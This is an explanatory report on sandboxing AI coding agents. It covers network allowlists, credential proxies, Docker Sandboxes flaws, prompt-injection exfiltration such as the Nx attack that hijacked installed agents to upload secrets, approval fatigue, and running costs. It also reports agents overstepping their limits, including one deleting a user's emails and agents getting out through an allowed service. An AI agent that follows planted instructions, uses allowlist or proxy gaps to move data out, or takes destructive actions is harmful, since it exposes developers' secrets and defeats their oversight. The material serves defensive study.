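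The comparison is harder still on a Mac. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less strongly than microVMs, but says the same claim is difficult to establish for Seatbelt. Seatbelt's weakness is that it leaves the agent on the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces a specific policy on what the agent may do. Which matters more depends on whether the attacker is trying to exploit the kernel or just to read a forbidden file. Prasakis calls this a research question that "deserves a study of its own". Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran all their tests on Linux, so their results can't answer it.

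## Why do network access and credentials matter as much as isolation?

An agent can leak data or misuse an account without breaking out of its sandbox. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a flaw that made this possible. Daytona's software passed the customer's API credential, a secret that identifies the account making a request, to a process inside the sandbox. The default sandbox also let programs become root without a password, so any program there could read the credential from memory and impersonate the customer. A microVM would not have prevented this, because the credential was already inside the sandbox. Daytona fixed the flaw in April 2026, on the day a researcher reported it.

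Docker Sandboxes use microVMs, but secrets still got into them. Docker introduced SSH access to its sandboxes on 24 July 2026 and released a patch five days later because the connections copied API keys and GitHub tokens from the developer's environment into the sandbox.

### Four ways to restrict the network

An egress allowlist names the destinations that a sandbox may contact. How much it protects depends on the details it can check:

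| Control | What it can tell apart | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, since it refuses every connection | Useful and harmful connections |
| Rules by port | Web traffic and SSH | A package registry and an attacker's website |
| Rules by host name | A package registry and an attacker's website | Two accounts on the same website |
| Rules by HTTP method and path | Downloading and uploading, or two repositories on one site | Harmless and harmful content in a permitted request |

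Blocking every network connection leaves the fewest gaps and works well for tests that run offline. However, it makes `npm install` fail and can cut the agent off from its model. Claude Code and Codex CLI avoid the second problem because they sandbox only the commands the agent runs.

Port rules such as Landlock's can't tell one website from another, so coding agents are usually restricted by host name instead. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and then allows only the addresses it found. Wang and Zheng chose this to stop an attacker from later pointing a permitted name at a different server. As a result, Sandlock can't accept a wildcard such as `*.github.com`. Many websites also share an address, so permission to contact one may allow contact with the others. In November 2026, Docker added a warning to its command-line help about cases where an allowed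 host and a blocked host share an address.

A filter can instead read the site's name as the connection opens. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that a program starts an encrypted web connection with a message called the Client Hello, which normally includes the site's name in readable form. A server that hosts many sites needs the name to choose the right certificate. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the real name and shows only the name of the company handling the traffic, such as Cloudflare. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added support for it in April 2026. As more programs adopt it, filters that read the name will have to block these connections or find the name another way.

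An allowlist also has to cover name lookups. In June 2026 Docker's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes from version 0.13.0 up to but not including 0.33.0. The sandbox's built-in name server didn't check lookups against the allowlist, and OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) says it forwarded any lookup to the host's resolver, the program that finds addresses for names. An agent could therefore have sent data out through DNS tunnelling even with a strict web allowlist. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers, but that alone wouldn't have helped here, because the resolver also has to refuse names that aren't on the list.

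Docker disclosed another gap on the same day. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), sandboxes that survived a restart of Docker's background service could again send ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, to any address. A developer who checked only the written policy would have missed both flaws, so it is worth testing from inside the sandbox that forbidden traffic is blocked.

### Inspecting encrypted requests

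HTTP rules can be much more precise because they can check each web request's method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something, and its path, which identifies the requested resource on the site. A company could let an agent download packages but not publish them, or read one GitHub repository but not create a new one.

HTTPS encrypts the method and the path, so a proxy has to stand in for the website to read them. When the agent's program connects, the proxy presents a certificate it has generated for the site. It decrypts the request, checks it against the rules, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site.

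Programs normally reject such a certificate, since an attacker spying on the connection would present one too. They accept only certificates signed by an authority they trust, so somebody has to add the proxy's own certificate authority to the trusted list inside the sandbox. It should stay off the developer's normal list, because anyone who stole its private key could then impersonate websites to the developer's browser as well.

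Sandlock leaves this inspection off by default and applies only its destination rules. Docker Sandboxes come with the extra certificate authority installed. Varlock, which has its own credential proxy, reports in *Docker Sandboxes* that Docker decrypts traffic to the hosts for which it supplies credentials. The proxy can read everything in that traffic, so it needs at least as much protection as the secrets it handles.

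Even HTTP rules depend on how a service arranges its requests. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, accepts both reads and writes at a single path, so a path rule can't separate them. Small changes in how a proxy matches requests can also affect these rules. Since version 0.53.0, Docker Sandboxes have ignored case when matching paths, and Docker told users to review any rules that relied on it.

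### What an allowed service can reach

An agent can use whatever an allowlisted service offers, including any ability to store data or contact other systems. Docker's *17,600 Actions* reports that in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, the agents got out through a service they were permitted to use.

The problem also occurs in more ordinary settings, such as GitHub. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how a script in the package looked for AI agents already installed on the machine and had them search for secrets. The Japanese technology site @IT reports in *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策* that the script then used logins already on the victims' machines to upload what it found to public repositories in their own GitHub accounts. The article cites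 a count by GitGuardian, a security company, of 2,349 secrets leaked from 1,079 repositories.

The attack ran on ordinary machines, and a sandbox that hid the home directory would have kept many of those secrets out of reach. But a hostname allowlist probably wouldn't have stopped the upload, because most developers need access to GitHub. To block the upload, they would have needed a rule against creating repositories, or a GitHub token without permission to create them.

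Long allowlists make this worse, since somebody would have to examine the features of each added site. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* reports Docker's warning that blocking everything except a long list of sites is closer to allowing everything than it looks. A team can keep the list short by giving the agent one internal package mirror instead of a dozen public sites.

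### How a credential proxy works

Attackers can use a leaked key within a minute. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images with decoy API keys in them, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round of 100 images, bots used more than half of the Amazon cloud keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. The researchers had placed the keys where bots routinely search, so a key that leaks elsewhere might go unused for longer, but a developer can't count on noticing the leak and cancelling the key in time.

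A credential proxy keeps the key out of the sandbox altogether. LangChain's *How Auth Proxy Secures Network Access for LangSmith Agent Sandboxes* gives the reason: an agent needs "the effect of the credential", meaning the ability to call a service, and doesn't need to hold the key. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy of this kind, which handles a request to Anthropic's API roughly as follows:

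1. The developer stores the real key on the host, normally in the operating system's password store.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, such as the text `proxy-managed`, where the agent expects to find a key.
3. The agent sends an ordinary HTTPS request to `api.anthropic.com`, and the request goes through the proxy on the host.
4. The proxy checks that the network policy allows the destination and that the stored key belongs with it.
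5. It writes the real key into the request and forwards the request to Anthropic.
6. Anthropic's answer comes back through the proxy to the agent.

If the agent prints all its settings or sends them to an attacker, it reveals only the placeholder key. The proxy also helps where host-name rules alone fall short. Under those rules, an agent that can reach `api.anthropic.com` could use an attacker's key to send private files to the attacker's account there. A proxy that always replaces the key sends the request to the developer's account instead, unless the service accepts a key somewhere the proxy doesn't check.

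The protection has some gaps. A service might repeat the key in an error message. For secrets that developers add themselves, Docker's proxy searches the service's response for the key and hides any copies, but it can miss a copy that the service has split up or altered. The proxy also doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which programs exchange over a connection that stays open. Docker adds keys only to HTTPS requests, so a tool with an old `http://` address gets no key.

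SSH keys need a different arrangement, because a program proves it has the key by signing a message. By default, Docker Sandboxes pass signing requests to a helper on the host, which signs them without revealing the key, though newer agent packages have to request this feature. An agent can't copy the key, but while the sandbox runs, it can use the key on any server that the network policy lets it reach.

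The agent can still do anything the key allows. Docker's instructions show how to supply the token from the developer's own GitHub command-line tool, and that token may cover every repository the developer can change. An agent in a sandbox for one project could then edit another project through GitHub, even though it can't see that project's files on the laptop. A separate token limited to the first project's repository would prevent this.

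### The Docker Sandboxes flaw of November 2026

A credential proxy must restrict where each key can be sent. On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in this restriction. The flaw involved kits, packages that set up an agent and list the credentials and network access it needs. When a developer installs a third-party kit, Docker prompts the developer to specify which credentials the kit may use and which sites may receive them.

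Docker recorded the approved sites, but according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report on the flaw, later runs checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and not that the request was going to an approved site. A malicious update to a kit could therefore have made the proxy send the real key to an attacker without a new approval. The log would have shown a permitted connection, with no sign that the proxy had added a key to it.

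PCQuest reports that the flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0 and credentials for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key. The published findings don't show that attackers used it widely.

This was a failure of authorization, so neither a stronger virtual machine nor a stricter seccomp filter would have helped. The microVM kept the agent away from the host, and the key never entered the sandbox. But the proxy that Docker trusted to hold the key acted as a confused deputy, sending the key to the wrong recipient on behalf of a program that had no right to redirect it.

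Version 0.55.0 checks the destination against the sites the developer approved. It keeps separate lists for API keys and for OAuth, which gives programs tokens after a user signs in. It treats an approval that lists no sites as no approval. Developers who used third-party kits on an affected version should update and consider replacing their keys, since they can't confirm from the log that a key stayed private.

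### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group of its security testers, treats three controls as mandatory for agents that may encounter prompt injection:

1. Block connections to arbitrary sites. An open network lets an attacker copy out source code and keys, or set up a remote shell, which is a connection for typing commands on the machine from elsewhere.
2. Block writes outside the project folder. Some files there run automatically, such as `~/.zshrc`, while others can redirect traffic. A changed address in `~/.gitconfig`, for instance, could send private data to an attacker.
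3. Block writes to the agent's own configuration files, even inside the project folder. These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, and a poisoned one in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the project.

Two of these are rules about files, but they also protect the network and credentials, because a command planted in a startup file would later run with the developer's keys and unrestricted network access.

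For the third control, NVIDIA would not let the agent edit the file even with the user's approval; the developer has to do it by hand. Docker has moved somewhat in this direction by making the skills store shared by its sandboxes read-only by default.

NVIDIA includes a separate kernel only in its second list, of recommended controls, along with keeping secrets out of the sandbox. The division between the lists draws on the team's experience of attacks, not a measured comparison, but it fits the cases above, where nobody needed to attack a kernel to get a credential.

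A team that allows network access to services like GitHub should probably also make it mandatory to block reads outside the project, because an agent may be able to use those services to upload any file it can read. NVIDIA only recommends this restriction, and its reasoning works if the network rules stop everything harmful from leaving.

NVIDIA recommends that the developer approve each exception separately, so that permission for one connection doesn't cover later ones. This could bring back the habit of approving without reading. To avoid that, NVIDIA suggests allowing normal work in the project folder without approval, permitting a few specific exceptions in advance, and prohibiting some actions outright across the company. The developer then sees a request only when something unusual happens.

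### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Data theft through prompt injection normally requires an agent that has access to private data, reads content an attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The attacker uses the content to give the agent instructions, and the outside communication to receive the data.

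A coding agent often has all three. If a developer asks it to fix a bug that a stranger reported on GitHub, the report is untrusted, the source code may be private, and the agent needs access to GitHub to deliver the fix. Splitting the work into stages with different rules, like those in Sandlock, can keep any one stage from having all three.

The GitHub bug fix might be split into three stages. The first stage reads the stranger's report and writes a short description of the bug, with no access to the private code. The second receives the description and the code, fixes the bug and runs the tests, but its commands have no network access. The third is a fixed script with no language model, which sends the finished change to one branch of the company's private repository.

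A planted instruction could pass from the report into the description and influence the second stage. That stage could write bad code, but it couldn't send the source code to the attacker. If the repository were public, though, the agent could put a secret into the change and the third stage would publish it, so a person would have to read the change before the script sent it.

The first two stages still need a connection to the model's provider, which a credential proxy can restrict to the developer's own account.

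Dividing a task also limits what the agent can do. An agent that gets stuck in the second stage can't look up an error message online, so the developer may have to download the documentation beforehand or add another stage where the agent can search online but can't see the code.

### Harm through access the task needs

None of these controls can stop an agent from misusing access that its task requires. An agent that fixes code can introduce a flaw, and one that sorts email can archive a message its user needed. Summer Yue's agent had permission to change her inbox, so neither an allowlist nor a credential proxy would have blocked it when it began deleting her messages.

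Narrower permissions reduce the possible damage. In the second round of the Stony Brook experiment, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions. None of the bots used those keys to run a model, although they had emptied the accounts behind unrestricted ones. An agent's key can have similar limits, such as a spending cap, access to only one repository, or permission to draft an email but not send it.

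A team can also delay the agent's actions until somebody has checked them. Sandlock already does this for file changes, and Wang and Zheng suggest extending it to the network by holding outgoing requests until the developer accepts the agent's work. This could suit an email or a pull request comment, but it wouldn't work for requests the agent needs answered before it can continue, such as database queries, which can also do damage.

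## How much does each kind get in a developer's way?

A developer who puts an agent in a sandbox may have to install tools twice, log in again and work out why a familiar command no longer runs. Prasakis asked people about such problems before he built SideKernel. Of the 80 respondents to his survey, 68 used coding agents, of whom 38.2% were using a sandbox and 51.5% had never tried one. The 33 current and former users could choose several difficulties from a list:

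| Difficulty | Respondents, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Setting everything up from scratch, including settings, tools and logins | 8 |
| Getting ports, local addresses or networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Initial installation | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |
| A mismatch of operating systems, such as a Linux-only sandbox on a Mac | 3 |
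| Usual tools that don't work inside | 2 |

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, an answer available only to that group.

Friction explains less about why 35 respondents had never used a sandbox. Respondents could give several reasons. Of the 35, 21 had never considered using one, 11 knew of no good option, nine thought the benefit wouldn't justify the effort, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. An easier sandbox might therefore keep existing users without attracting many new ones, unless agents come with it switched on. Seven said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Some of them may already have been using a kernel-capability sandbox, so the 51.5% figure for people who had never used a sandbox is probably somewhat too high.

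Prasakis treats the survey as an informal signal, since the sample was small and he wrote the answer options himself. Current users mostly named Docker Sandboxes (12 people), full virtual machines (9) and nono (7), but the published results don't link the difficulties to particular tools, so the survey can't rank the families.

### The same tasks in each family

A kernel-capability sandbox leaves the agent among the developer's own files and tools, while the other families start from a separate system. Most of the differences in daily work follow from this:

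| Task | Kernel-capability sandbox | Local container or microVM | Remote workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First setup | Switch it on, then add rules as commands fail | Choose or build an image with the project's tools | Connect the repository and write a setup script |
| File sharing | The agent edits the real files | The agent sees the project folder, and other files need a mount or a copy | Changes usually travel through Git |
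| Local ports | Often reachable directly from the developer's browser | Need forwarding to the host | Need a connection across the network |
| Editor | Works as before | Edits the shared folder or connects to the container | Connects remotely or edits a downloaded copy |
| Logins | Existing ones work if the rules allow access | Need a new login or a credential proxy | Need credentials from the service or a proxy |
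| Missing tools | Few | Anything absent from the image | Anything the setup script doesn't install |
| Denials | Files, ports and network | Mostly network | Mostly network |

Initial setup can be quick. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) tells Claude Code users to type `/sandbox`, and Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* describes an early preview of Docker Sandboxes that started with one command. Much of the work comes later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability.

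When an agent working on a website starts a test server, the developer opens it in a browser at `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself. Under Landlock or Seatbelt, the server runs directly on the developer's machine, so this works if the rules let the agent open a port. In a container or microVM, the server has a separate network address, and software has to forward the port to the host. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, says its cloud agents can open and use the software they build in their own virtual machines. That helps the agent check its work, but a developer who wants to try the page still needs a connection to that machine or a local copy.

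Remote workspaces are more convenient in one clear way, because local agents compete with each other and with the developer for the computer's resources, while each of Cursor's cloud agents has its own machine. In February 2026, cloud agents created more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merged. Its developers evidently put up with the agents working on separate machines, although Cursor has a reason to use a service it sells.

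Logins take more work to set up when the sandbox runs outside the host. With SideKernel, the developer enters the Mac's password once, and a credential proxy then shares the host's Claude login. Cloudflare also keeps credentials outside its hosted sandboxes, but in its example the developer writes a small function that adds the token to requests for a private service.

Some missing tools can't be installed. On a Mac, Linux containers and microVMs can't run Mac programs, so an agent in SideKernel can't test an app built with SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for app interfaces. Haugland (2026) writes in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor rejected containers on Macs because they run only Linux programs. Cursor rejected virtual machines because of their startup delay and memory use, and chose Seatbelt. On Windows, it runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for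 running Linux, because most of Windows's sandboxing features suit browsers better than developer tools.

Other tools need something outside the sandbox. *How we contain Claude across products* describes running local MCP servers inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because updates to the machine caused problems with software the servers depended on, and because some servers needed databases on the host. It moved the main agent program out too, because a failed startup had left users with no working agent to help them fix it. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

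Denials waste the most time when their cause is unclear. A blocked command may fail with only a message that it couldn't open a file, which could also be caused by wrong file permissions. Haugland reports that Cursor's agents kept retrying the same blocked command without asking for wider access. Cursor then added the responsible restriction to the error messages and, in some cases, a suggestion to request more access. The agents recovered better and scored higher on Cursor's internal benchmark, though the company didn't publish the size of the improvement.

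### Five sandboxes and 23 tests

Prasakis turned the three most common groups of complaints into 23 tests and ran them on Macs. A sandbox passed if it had a built-in way to do the task, such as pasting an image into Claude Code or keeping an installed package after a restart.

| Sandbox | File sharing, out of 9 | Networking, out of 5 | Setup, out of 9 | Total, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
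| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

In one test, the developer edited a shared file on the host, and none of the five notified a program watching that file inside the sandbox. A test server that reloads a page after each edit might therefore keep showing the old version.

SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes tied for the lead at 19, with different strengths. Only SideKernel let developers paste images into Claude Code or share the host's login. Docker Sandboxes did best on networking and was the only one to list the sites the sandbox had contacted.

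A task could pass even if it was difficult. Prasakis recorded the effort in separate notes and kept it out of the score, because he was testing his own product and wanted to limit the role of his own judgement. He also fixed the pass criteria in advance, but he chose the tests himself and used the results to improve SideKernel.

He also seems to have marked his competitors too generously on one test. To pass it, a sandbox had to fetch a file from outside the shared folder without a command on the host. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM all needed such a command, but he passed them anyway. Under the written rule, Docker Sandboxes would drop to 18 and SideKernel would lead alone.

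All five products are local microVMs, so the scores don't show whether an ordinary container, a kernel-capability sandbox or a remote workspace would be easier to use.

### Approval fatigue

Without a sandbox, an agent may interrupt its user dozens of times in a session to ask permission to run a command. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's articles earlier that year. The high approval rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless and deserve approval.

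An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on real projects. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and presented the results as a case for automated checks.

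Independent surveys suggest that the problem is also common in ordinary work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice, and 43% among those who didn't. Warning people about the risks may therefore do little to make them read more carefully.

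In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handled permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so some respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

Reading a prompt doesn't always help, because it usually shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts in 31 of 290 reports and automatic approval in 80.

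New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and in Anthropic's data experienced users do so about twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so they are still paying attention. But by the time they step in, a harmful command may already have run.

### How far sandboxing reduces interruptions

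A sandbox lets an agent run commands without asking the developer for permission, as long as their effects stay within set limits. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, and it repeated the figure in May 2026. It didn't publish the number of users, the period, the tasks or the method of comparison. Its staff may also have worked on different projects and used different settings than its customers.

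Cursor's figure is smaller. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents "stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones", but doesn't define a stop or say whether Cursor counted stops per request or per hour of work. About a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox at the time. If users chose whether to turn the sandbox on, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic's sandbox may not be twice as effective as Cursor's, because Anthropic measured prompts and Cursor measured stops, which may be different things. If half of an agent's stops were permission prompts and the other half were questions about the task, an 84% cut in prompts would reduce all stops by 42%, close to Cursor's result. Neither company reported whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully, which matters most for approval fatigue.

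Both figures come from kernel-capability sandboxes. A team using a container or a remote workspace can turn off all the prompts and rely on the outer boundary. Anthropic supplies a development container for this.

Auto mode also reduces prompts, by having a second model check the agent's actions. Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. But it missed 17% in an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. Unlike a sandbox, auto mode can judge whether the user wanted an action.

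### How friction weakens a sandbox

Developers who get tired of prompts often widen the agent's permissions. Anthropic says that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node command, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of those sessions may have run in a container or virtual machine, where bypassing the checks is less risky, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

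Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes the same problem with its users' lists of approved commands. Even the search tool `find` can delete files. Cursor chose to build a sandbox instead of making the lists more detailed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly says that an "always allow" rule quietly widens the agent's access, while a sandbox that approves commands automatically keeps access limited if it is configured correctly.

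A badly configured sandbox can make developers less careful without protecting them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that, inside a container, an agent's own sandbox may lack kernel features it needs and fall back without telling the user. The developer might then approve requests more freely because of a restriction that isn't in place.

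The shortcuts differ between kinds of sandbox. In Claude Code's command sandbox, a tired developer can approve a request to run a blocked command outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork's original virtual machine had no component that could grant such an exception. Developers using a container may mount their whole home folder to avoid copying files, and those using a remote workspace may give it a token that covers every repository to avoid setting up a narrower one.

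Features that make a sandbox easier to use can also create risks. SideKernel automatically makes any port opened inside the sandbox available on the Mac, which resolves one of the two most common complaints in the survey. Prasakis accepts that a hostile agent could use this to expose a malicious service to the host.

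## What does each kind cost to run, and how does it scale?

A sandbox takes time to start, uses memory and disk space, and can slow down the programs inside it. Somebody also has to keep it patched. Most of these overheads are low for a kernel-capability sandbox because it has no image or second kernel. For containers and remote workspaces, the running cost often depends more on what the agent needs inside and how long it sits idle than on the isolation mechanism.

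### Starting a sandbox

Wang and Zheng timed `/bin/echo`, a command that only prints text, on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Running it in Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Running it in a new Docker container took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock, or roughly a quarter of a second. Both figures are medians of 20 runs after a warm-up, so they exclude the time to download an image.

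An agent that runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new container, would spend about eight seconds of every minute starting containers, compared with 0.15 seconds of added delay under Sandlock. If the agent kept one container open for the whole session, most of the startup delay would occur only once.

Wang and Zheng also list approximate startup times of 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for rootless Docker. They benchmarked only Sandlock and ordinary Docker, so these figures are rough guides.

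Getting the agent's tools into the sandbox can take much longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a container whose image wasn't yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to be ready with three Python packages loaded. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15 of those seconds over a fast connection, while starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1. *SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) reports start times for 32 sandboxed tools. Most took two to four seconds, and the heaviest took about 20.

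*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 runs in which Claude Code worked on software tasks in containers. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, not counting downloads. Runs averaged 5.8 minutes with one model and 10.8 with the other, so setup took minutes. Most of the delay occurred because Podman, an alternative to Docker, had to change the recorded owner of the files in each large image. Other container setups may avoid this step, so the percentages may not apply to all containers.

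A kernel-capability sandbox normally avoids these delays because the tools are already on the developer's machine.

### Slowdown while commands run

Wang and Zheng also tested Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 50 clients sending small requests. Sandlock handled 75,200 writes a second, against 75,500 with no sandbox, a difference within normal variation. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed, and its slowest 1% of requests took roughly three times as long. Because Redis answers each request very quickly, small overheads show up clearly, and a compiler would probably lose much less speed.

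The Redis test used Sandlock's default rules, which the kernel enforces by itself. If a developer restricts connections by host name, Sandlock's supervisor has to handle every message the program sends. Sending 256 bytes and getting a reply then took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker took 19. The extra 35 microseconds is negligible for a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. But a test suite that exchanged a million small messages with a local database would take about 35 seconds longer.

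*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor adds 2–5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads. Neither matters much to an agent that mostly waits for a model. A coding agent reads more files, but in Zheng and colleagues' runs, the agent's commands and other tool calls took 13–24% of the total time. Even if gVisor slowed all of them by 40%, the whole task would take about 5–10% longer.

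Agents on a shared server can also slow each other down. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses to run sandboxes while training and testing its models. When urgent and background tasks shared a processor core, the urgent ones took 45.2% longer to respond. DeepSeek reduced this slowdown to 17.3% by giving background tasks lower priority and keeping them off cores that were running urgent ones.

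### How many agents fit on a server

Memory usually runs out before processor time. The agents in Zheng and colleagues' runs used on average only 13.2% of one processor core with one model and 7.6% with the other. They needed about 185 MB of memory between commands, mainly for Claude Code itself. Tests and package installations raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme task, they raised it to 4,060 MB, although memory use averaged 264 MB.

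This makes it hard to choose a memory limit. If an operator reserves 4 GB for each agent, a server with 128 GB holds 32 agents, and most of its memory is usually unused. If the operator sets the limit near the average, the kernel may kill the container during a test run, and the agent loses its work. Zheng and colleagues propose separate limits for each command, since a test run needs far more memory than `git status`. In an early trial with agents competing for memory, their system cut the slowest response times of high-priority agents by 29%.

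*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. Its containers used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at their peak, so 512 of them would need about 100 GB, or 5% of the memory of a 2 TB server. That total seems to be calculated rather than measured, because the efficiency tests ran 64 requests at a time. Most of the tasks involved mathematics, science or reading documents. An agent that builds a large program could need 20 times as much memory, so a team should measure its own projects before buying servers.

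DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. Its servers have about 1.6 TB of memory each on average, which works out at roughly 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. The fourfold gap isn't all microVM overhead, because DeepSeek uses containers and microVMs for different tasks. MicroVMs waste memory in two ways. The host and the guest can each keep a copy of the same file, and a guest doesn't automatically return memory it has finished with. Huang and colleagues cut memory use by 21.2% in a test by clearing out old file data and reporting free memory to the host.

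An operator can also run more agents than fit in memory at once by rotating their sandboxes in and out of it. *TenonAgent* (2026) tests such a system with 8 GB of memory for all the sandboxes. With all the system's controls on, no sandbox ran out of memory. Without the control on memory growth, sandboxes ran out of memory three times and the whole workload took 44% longer.

Kernel rules add little memory, but the commands an agent runs still need memory. Four agents on a laptop would use about 0.75 GB while idle between commands. If all four ran demanding tests at once, they could need 16 GB.

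### Storing images

Most of the container images in Zheng and colleagues' runs were 3–4 GB, and the images for 111 tasks filled 456 GB. One collection of coding tasks needs 6 TB for its separate images. Cheng and colleagues instead used one shared image of about 1.1 GB and had their agents install any missing packages as they worked. This saves disk space but takes time in each session and requires a network connection, which a strict sandbox might block.

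DeepSeek keeps its images on shared storage, and each server fetches only the parts a sandbox reads. In a sample of images for five programming languages, programs read 4–13% of the data. When Huang and colleagues downloaded complete images instead, the work took 1.7 times as long.

DeepSeek also stores the operating system, the project and the agent's tools as separate layers and combines them when a sandbox starts. When a shared tool is updated, DeepSeek rebuilds only that tool's layer. If 300 projects each had a single combined image, the same update would require rebuilding all 300 images.

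### Saving and restoring

Snapshots let a service pause an idle sandbox and let an agent return to an earlier state to try another solution. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) compared their system with self-hosted versions of E2B and CubeSandbox, which both save and restore whole virtual machines. On a 96-core server, they replayed searches in which an agent tried different fixes for real software bugs.

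| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 1.9 ms |

A search averaged about 26 saves and 28 restores, which would take roughly 40 seconds in total with either E2B or CubeSandbox. DeltaBox's restores would take about 0.05 seconds, and it can save while the agent waits for the model.

DeltaBox is faster because little changes between steps. It saves files by freezing the current layer and putting later changes in a new one. It saves the running program by keeping a frozen copy of the process in memory. A restored process shares that copy's memory and duplicates only the parts it changes. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen copy to free memory, it restores the process from disk in about 9 milliseconds.

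DeltaBox isn't fully comparable with E2B and CubeSandbox. It restores a process inside a running microVM, so all attempts at one task share a guest kernel, while the other two give each attempt its own virtual machine. Speed matters most for search and training, where an agent returns to earlier states many times. A developer would hardly notice a one-second save in an ordinary coding session that pauses once or twice.

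### Keeping sandboxes ready

A service can hide a slow start by keeping a pool of sandboxes already running. When a request arrives, the service hands one over and starts a replacement. The pool's size depends on how often requests arrive and how long a sandbox takes to start. With six requests a minute and a 20-second start, two requests arrive on average while a replacement is starting, so the pool needs at least two sandboxes, plus spares for busy moments.

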